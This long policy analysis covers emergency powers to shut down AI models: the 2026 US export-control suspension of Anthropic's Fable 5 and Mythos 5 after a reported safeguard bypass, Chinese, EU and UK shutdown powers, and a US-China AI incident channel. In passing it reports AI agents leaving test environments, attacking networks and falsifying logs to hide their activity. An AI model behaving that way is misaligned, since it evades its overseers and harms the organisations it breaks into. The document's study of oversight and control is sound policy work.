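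The concern was broadly that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and might exploit the model's hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the bypass. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading laboratories.

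Daily talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

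On 30 June a third letter lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

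### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods, so a company can break them by emailing a design. A company can even export controlled technology without sending it abroad: if it reveals the technology to a foreigner in the United States, the regulations count this as a "deemed export" to the country that person comes from.

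BIS can publish a rule for a whole industry, or it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials had often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. They had never used one to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

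Lawyers had to guess the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Just Security had expected the department to rely on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. The letter instead cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

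Whether these provisions fit depends on what the department was trying to control:

| Possible target | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights | Small, because weights are easiest to treat as technology |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who seek help with items already under control, such as tools for cyberattacks | The letter restricts the models and does not mention particular answers |
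| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Using a model remotely may not count as an export |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found it plausible that the government had the authority. He noted that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover some of a model's answers. If so, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. He wrote this the day before the letter became public.

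Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes the legal basis of the published letter. Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, but the letter restricted foreigners from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable 5's users never see its weights or source code.

The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy Fable 5's abilities from its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat sharing a program's executable version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also suggests that an exception for widely disseminated software might protect Fable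 5. That argument looks weaker because Anthropic sold access to the model but never published it.

Earlier BIS advisory opinions support the objection about remote use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring such access under control, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Together, the opinions and the bill weaken the government's position, but the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because Congress sometimes passes a law only to clarify a power that an agency already has.

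Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because he also doubted that remote use is an export. The department probably could restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but its claim that it can control every foreign customer's use is much weaker.

Legion LegalTech, a California customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, took that claim to court on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to cancel. Anthropic had complied without waiting for a ruling because defying the letter could have meant criminal penalties. An order of doubtful legality can therefore work as a shutdown power as long as the company chooses to comply rather than challenge it.

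### How well it worked as a shutdown procedure

The procedure's main strength was its speed, which could matter a great deal during an attack. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours, and Lutnick did not have to wait for other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

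The public evidence for an emergency is thin. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time it complied. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, and all eight could. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the government's letter did not restrict. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a separate letter calling for the restrictions to end, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

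Anthropic had an obvious interest in those test results. They show that this demonstration was unremarkable, but they do not rule out that a determined attacker could widen the bypass. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that assesses them. The government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge the risks for themselves. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to understand why the government treated the matter as an emergency.

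The order was also imprecise, because nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. It would have blocked a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, observes that Anthropic could have cut off far fewer people if it had collected its users' nationality. Anthropic would then have followed the order more exactly, but it would have had to hold sensitive data on every customer. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign employees could also exclude researchers the company needed to repair the fault.

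Mythos 5 was an odd target because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5. Officials may have had a separate worry, since Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in their conversations. The department's letter gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which concern led it to include Mythos 5.

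The eventual fix was much narrower than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Training the classifier took time, but Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests to the older model in the meantime. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act, it shares the blame for the shutdown.

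Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. It could apply for a licence, but the letter did not say what it would have to prove. Spencer Fane found no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal in the letter of 30 June either, so a second suspension could begin in the same way. Customers had even less say. TechSpot reported Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Legion was in a lawsuit and had reason to stress its losses, but the risk was real for any business that had built its product on one model.

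Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. American institutions on the approved list were without it for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The public record does not show how many weaknesses went unrepaired as a result, so nobody can compare that harm with the attacks the order may have prevented. Fable 5's users also face a lasting inconvenience, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

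The test for restarting the models was the weakest part of the suspension. On 18 June, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria would end the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The second letter to Anthropic said only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and the third relied on broad commitments. Neither letter to Anthropic set a measurable standard that another developer could use to avoid the same treatment.

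Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such scores to decide when to suspend a model and when to allow it back. Officials should not leave the scoring to developers alone, since Anthropic has already put this bypass in its mildest category.

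### Supporters and critics

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be certain. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the "conservative move", because it stops the export first and leaves the technical argument for later. This reasoning is persuasive when a threat could spread within hours, but it requires someone independent to hear the argument soon afterwards. Here, the argument could be made only in a private negotiation with the department that had issued the order.

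*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the controls as a step towards government-wide standards. He also told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. OpenAI had already complied with an informal request by releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

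Critics called the order incoherent or saw favouritism in it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the move "baffling" from an administration that had loosened controls on chip sales to China. Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein added that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI weakens the case that officials singled out Anthropic, although Anthropic received a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

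Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's warnings about AI for the intervention. Two days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the order fitted part of his proposal, because it concerned cybersecurity and apparently drew on an outsider's finding. But he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, so Anthropic could object to the order without contradicting itself.

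### Allies and Chinese competitors

Allied politicians treated the suspension as a warning about depending on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", Just Security reported. The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory. These statements are not evidence that any government has replaced an American model.

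Chinese developers saw the suspension as an opportunity. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", according to Fortune (2026). It is plausible that customers would switch, since a company can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines, where a letter from the US government could not cut off access.

The available figures cannot confirm it, because the rise of Chinese models began months before the suspension. On OpenRouter, a platform through which customers reach many developers' models, Chinese models had handled at least 30% of companies' usage every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% over the previous year. Park (2026), citing a CNBC investigation, put the weekly peak at 46% by the middle of 2026. Price could also explain the rise, since Chinese open models typically cost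 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

Spending data also don't isolate the suspension's effect. The payments company Ramp found that the share of its AI-buying customers who paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026), but five of those months had passed before the suspension began. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare Anthropic's customers with similar customers of other American developers in the weeks before and after 12 June.

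## Shutdown powers in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Officials in China can order a company to suspend a public AI service, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. Both powers come from rules on AI, so neither authority would have to rely on export controls as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Lawmakers designed these powers mainly for unlawful services and unsafe products, and they may be poorly suited to an AI agent that has left its developer's control. The British government considered an emergency power and rejected it.

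### China's binding powers

The Interim Measures for generative AI services contain the most direct power. Under Article 21, officials punish a breach using other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, if those laws set a penalty. Otherwise they can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The CAC shares this work with the police, the industry ministry and other authorities, each within its own field.

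Article 21 applies only when a company has broken the rules, so it is better suited to a chatbot that produces banned content than to an accident. If a company met every requirement and its agent still broke into someone else's network, officials would have to identify a breach before they could act. Article 21 also does not cover a model that the company runs only internally.

The Cybersecurity Law has a wider reach. It applies to "network operators", which include a cloud company that rents out chips and a laboratory that runs an unreleased model on its own cluster. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 renumbered the three articles that matter most in an emergency:

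- Article 57 (formerly 55) applies once a cybersecurity incident has happened. The authorities must start their emergency plan and require network operators to take technical and other measures to stop the harm from spreading.
- Article 58 (formerly 56) lets departments at provincial level or above summon the head of a network operator when they find a relatively large security risk. The operator must then remove the danger as they require.
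- Article 60 (formerly 58) lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency.

Article 58 would probably help most with a dangerous model, because officials can use it before any harm occurs, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident first. Article 58 does not mention switching off a model, but its wording does not rule that out. Article 60 is much cruder, because cutting a region's connections would isolate every hospital and bank there as well as the agent. Chinese authorities did this before the law existed, when they cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots in July 2009.

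The amendments' new article on AI creates no power to order a shutdown. The maximum fine rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which a large developer could easily pay. The other penalties, which include closing an app and revoking a business licence, are a greater threat to such a company.

General emergency law could fill some of the remaining gaps. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets local governments halt business activities that might make a disaster worse. In some public-security emergencies they can also control the electricity supply to an area, which would let them stop a data centre whose operator did not cooperate. The State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security to what officials must prepare for, but such plans assign tasks to departments and do not create new powers over companies.

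A company can ask for a hearing before Chinese officials impose a penalty such as closing its business. Once they issue the order, it has 60 days to request a review within the government or six months to sue, but neither step normally suspends the order. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a company would have little chance of overturning an order that senior officials considered important to national security.

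Officials could stop a hosted model by ordering the developer, the cloud operator or both to shut it down. Article 20 of the Interim Measures directs the CAC to have Chinese network companies block services based abroad that break Chinese rules. Models with open weights are harder to stop. Officials could make the developer and Chinese download sites remove the files, and could then pursue each Chinese company that runs a public service on the model, but they could do nothing about copies on servers abroad. This matters a great deal in China because leading developers there, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. Although the Chinese state has broader legal powers than the American government, it therefore has less practical control over much of what its own developers have built.

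The publicly known Chinese suspensions have concerned content and compliance, not loss of control. In 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing suspended an AI website's writing function for 15 days after the site generated prohibited material. During the first phase of a national campaign in 2025, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products but did not say how many it suspended.

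### China's guidance on emergency stops

Official guidance deals with loss of control much more directly than the binding rules do. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer note that loss of control comes first in its appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which calls for a control system that leaves the final decision to humans. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists related measures for each stage of a model's life, such as a way to return to an earlier version during development and keeping logs during operation.

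Geopolitechs compares the framework to an instruction manual. But the framework does not specify who decides that a situation is extreme, who operates the one-click control, or what happens if a company has not built one. Because it is guidance, officials cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it.

The framework's new risk grades might eventually trigger shutdown requirements. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the five grades run from low to extremely serious and depend on how intelligent an AI system is, and where and how widely people use it. A regulator could require a tested emergency stop for every system in the highest grades. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after the framework appeared, the standards committee invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal standard. They find the framework's answer to open models unsatisfying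 because it only proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

The same committee's advisory guide to emergency response can likewise help a willing company prepare, but it cannot replace an order.

A comprehensive AI law could make such advice binding, but China had not passed one by the end of 2025. The State Council had planned to submit a draft in both 2023 and 2024, then adopted the vaguer aim of legislating for AI's "healthy development". In 2025 Geopolitechs wrote that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through the standards committee instead. It is unconfirmed whether any rules on AI agents issued in 2026 include a power to stop the agents.

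### How the European Commission could withdraw a model

The EU AI Act contains a power to take a general-purpose model off the market, though it gets less attention than developers' everyday duties. An opinion piece by a software executive, TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, describes the EU's approach as continuous testing and monitoring, and points out that Article 55 has "no mention of a red button". That is accurate for Article 55, but Article 93 goes further. The path to a withdrawal could run as follows:

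1. The AI Office learns of a possible danger, for example from an incident report or an alert by the independent experts appointed under the Act.
2. The office asks the developer for documents and, if necessary, evaluates the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives.
3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
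4. If the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk.
5. The Commission can request the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its request, so in practice the request works as an order.

It is unclear how much evidence the Commission needs to demand a withdrawal. The Act ties risk-reducing measures to an evaluation's findings, but allows a restriction, withdrawal or recall wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission could argue that it may demand a withdrawal before finishing an evaluation. A developer could reply that the most severe measure should require at least as much evidence as a milder one. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission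 would in any case have to explain why a restriction was not enough. It could probably do that if an attack were under way, but not if its only evidence were a worrying test result that the developer was already addressing.

A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The Act defines both terms for AI systems, not for the models inside them, so how they apply to models is open to dispute. If a model is hosted, the developer can carry out either measure by refusing requests from the EU. Neither measure would affect copies of an open-weights model that others have already downloaded. Article 93 applies only to the developer, so the Commission could not use it to order a cloud provider or a download site to act.

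The power also applies only within the EU. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it in Asia, and an agent running in an American data centre could still attack a European company. If the agent was using an unreleased model, as in much of the Hugging Face incident, there might be nothing on the European market to withdraw.

### Speed, fines and rights in the European Union

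The Act sets no deadline for moving from a first warning to a withdrawal. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product-safety rules. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but must keep complying unless the court suspends the decision.

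Under Article 101, the maximum fine for ignoring a measure is the same as for refusing access to a model, which for a large developer means 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would take in the equivalent of a 3% fine there in less than two months:

0.03 ÷ 0.20 × 365 ≈ 55 days

A fine of that size might not persuade a developer to withdraw its main product from Europe. But European banks and public bodies would hesitate to keep using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and the Commission could presumably fine the developer again for a continuing breach.

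No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties.

Europe's best-known suspension of an AI service used data-protection law instead. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority urgently ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control over their data. The dispute concerned privacy and children's access, not loss of control over AI, but the order showed that a European regulator can take a hosted service offline in one country almost at once. The authority also published a list of conditions OpenAI had to meet to return, which the American government did not do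 for Anthropic in 2026.

The AI Act's "stop button" requirement, in Article 14, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the person supervising the system can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. For example, a nurse could stop a faulty monitoring tool in one ward. Article 14 gives officials no power to order a stop, and it covers a general-purpose model only if someone builds the model into a high-risk system. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

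### Britain's argument over a last-resort power

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential services from cyberattacks. ControlAI, a campaign group that backed him, published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The amendment would have let ministers use regulations to give themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", in an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs supported the plan but the government did not endorse it.

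Sobel's plan included practical requirements that the American AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Data centres would have had to install equipment for carrying out an order and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could have restarted only once they had reduced the risk and begun monitoring for further incidents.

The plan would have required ministers to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. In a fast attack, waiting for a hearing could defeat the purpose of the order, and it would be safer to let operators challenge the order while obeying it. An AI company also often rents chips in someone else's data centre, in which case the AI company, not the data centre, deploys the model. If a court read the amendment's wording strictly, ministers might have to shut the whole building to stop one customer's model.

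Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords in September. He said the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that he wanted a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that would stop the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

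The government rejected the emergency power on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, LBC reported. The government preferred to rely on companies' responsibility for their products, the work of UK AISI and the stronger cyber rules in the Bill. Officials said they were still considering whether to add targeted measures for the most serious risks.

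The spokesperson was right that a British order could not stop a model in a foreign data centre. Every country's shutdown power has the same limit, but the British power could still be useful. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, pointed out that attackers might use British data centres, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers could then stop the attack at its source.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported a more fundamental objection from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems created in the United States. This is a good reason to seek international agreement as well, but a country might also need an emergency power for other dangers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported the view that British firms also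 need to depend less on foreign technology. The suspension of Fable 5 supports that view, since an American order cut off British users without any British decision.

The executive writing in TechRadar argued that no shutdown power would have prevented the year's accidents, because companies had misconfigured their test environments and did not know what their agents could reach. This is persuasive about prevention, but a shutdown power is meant for use after prevention has failed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face remained active for days. He proposed instead that companies know every agent's credentials and be able to revoke them separately, which would also make a government order more precise if one were needed.

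The risk of cutting off useful AI is a stronger reason for caution. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was promoting this work, but the figures suggest how much defenders might lose if ministers shut down the wrong system during an attack.

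### What existing British law could reach

British ministers already have a general emergency power that they could use against some AI systems. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK. Such damage includes disruption to communications or to supplies of energy or money, so a severe AI-driven attack on the electricity grid would probably qualify. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, so they could order a data centre to shut down.

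The Act also has the limits that the American federal bill lacks. The government can make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law is insufficient or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Courts can review the regulations. The government did not use these powers in the Act's first two decades, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well they would work in an AI emergency.

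Clement-Jones was therefore right that Britain has no clear power designed for the purpose, but ministers would still have some options. Their main problem would be a lack of preparation. The 2004 Act does not require data centres to build a way of isolating one customer's model or to practise using it, and officials could not create that capability at short notice. The maximum penalty for breaking emergency regulations is also low, at three months in prison and a fine.

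Other powers are narrower. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the media regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that fails to protect its users. This power could be used against a chatbot that produces illegal images, but it would not stop an agent attacking a company's network. The data-protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as its Italian counterpart did, but only if the company has breached data-protection law.

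### What the British bill would add

The UK government's own proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill include something close to a shutdown power over the use of a particular product. In August it proposed letting ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies that pose a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). The proposed text, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let a minister prohibit the use of a product or service, or require an organisation to disable it, if this was necessary and proportionate, wherever the supplier is based.

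If a foreign model became dangerous, a minister could use such a direction to make an electricity company stop using it, but the model would keep running for everyone else. The company would have to be on a list of organisations that Parliament had approved in advance, except under a faster procedure for urgent cases.

The minister would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier, explain the decision and allow a reasonable time to comply. The minister could skip the consultation and withhold the reasons on national security grounds. The minister could also require the recipient to keep the direction secret. Secrecy might prevent attackers from learning about a weakness, but it would make it hard for the public to notice if a minister misused the power.

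The Bill also regulates data centres and lets ministers give national-security directions to the organisations it regulates. A minister might be able to direct a data centre to disconnect a dangerous system. If so, the government disagrees with Sobel and Clement-Jones less than it seems to, and it mainly refused an explicit power over AI and a duty to prepare for using it.

Ministers have moved closer to their critics on gathering information about AI incidents, but not on shutdown powers. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was planning its response to cases in which AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control and near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen, leaving the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance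 protections against AI cyber threats*.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warns that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, who works for the security company HelmGuard, considers the clause too weak. In *Cyber security*, he describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and points out that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. He also reports that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either account, the clause would help officials investigate an agent but would not let them order anyone to stop it.

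The Bill was still not law at the start of December. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control over AI and that people must be able to "step in" when it goes wrong. The announcement included a promise to pass the Bill but no new power to order a shutdown in the UK.

### The powers side by side

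The table separates laws in force from proposals. "Known use" means a publicly known use against an AI service or model.

| Power and status | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | How a company can object | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures, Article 21 (in force) | Breach of the rules, if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious | CAC or another competent authority | No set deadline; officials may first allow time to correct | Government review or lawsuit; the order normally stays in force | 15-day suspension of a website's writing function in 2024 |
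| China: Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57, 58 and 60 (in force) | An incident, a relatively large security risk or a major public-security emergency | Competent authorities; State Council for regional limits on communications | Can be immediate | Limited in practice when national security is involved | None known for loss of control |
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | "Necessary and appropriate"; serious concern after an evaluation for risk-reducing measures | European Commission | Normally at least ten working days for a reply; faster if urgent | Hearing; General Court within two months | None known |
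| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (in force) | Urgent threat of serious damage in the UK that existing law cannot deal with | The government, with Parliament's approval within seven days | Can be immediate; lapses after 30 days at most | Court review | None known |
| UK: directions on suppliers (proposed) | National security risk from a product or service | Secretary of State | Consultation first, unless national security prevents it | Consultation; court review | Not in force |
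| United States: AI Kill Switch Act, AI Emergency Button Act and California plan (proposed); export controls (in force) | From an incident or imminent catastrophe to a national security concern | Homeland Security, the company, state officials or the Commerce Department, depending on the design | Can be immediate | Court review in the Kill Switch Act and California plan; no hearing before the export order | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days |

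## Warning other countries about an incident

A government can enforce a shutdown order only against people and companies within its reach. If an agent running in one country breaks into a network in another, the victim's government can disconnect the network but usually cannot make the foreign developer stop the agent. The developer's government might be able to, but it may not know about the breach. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from a company email 12 weeks later.

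The United States or China could also mistake an accident for an attack by the other. An agent that has left its test environment can look much like a human intruder, because it may steal passwords and work from rented servers. The American broadcaster VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator who found falsified logs at a power company would reasonably suspect a person.

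The two governments are also quick to suspect each other. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American utilities' networks, and in 2025 China accused the NSA of attacking its national time service. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

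### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023, when they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

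Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry described almost the same agreement but used the terms "China-US AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Both governments said the next exchange would take place no later than November.

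The White House did not define "incident". Stan reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The announcement did not include that criterion.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public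 summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects.

Bessent described warnings from the country the model came from. But the victim may notice the incident first, as Hugging Face did in July, so the channel should also let a government ask whether an intruder is the other country's agent.

The Shenzhen meetings of 18 and 19 November added broad principles but few details. After Xi and Trump met on 19 November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety risks and AI that always remains under human control. It did not mention the incident channel. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

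Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. None of these statements announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

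### What a working channel needs

The table compares the requirements for a useful alert with what governments have made public. The two governments may have settled more in private.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic duty to report | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027; China's rules for network operators | A US federal duty; a Chinese deadline for developers whose agents escape |
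| Agreed threshold | Nothing public | A shared definition of an incident |
| Named staff with technical skills | Possible hosts, such as CAISI and the CAC | A public decision on who staffs each end |
| Authentication | Nothing public | A way to prove that a message is genuine |
| Protection of secrets | Domestic confidentiality rules, such as those in SB 53 | Limits on how the recipient may use an alert |
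| Expected reply | Nothing public | A deadline for answering and agreed first steps |

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The American rules are a weak basis for this because California gives companies 15 days to report, so Washington could promise prompt alerts and still send one two weeks late. Under China's four-hour rule, the CAC would quickly learn of an intrusion at a Chinese hospital, but perhaps not of one by a Chinese company's agent at an American hospital.

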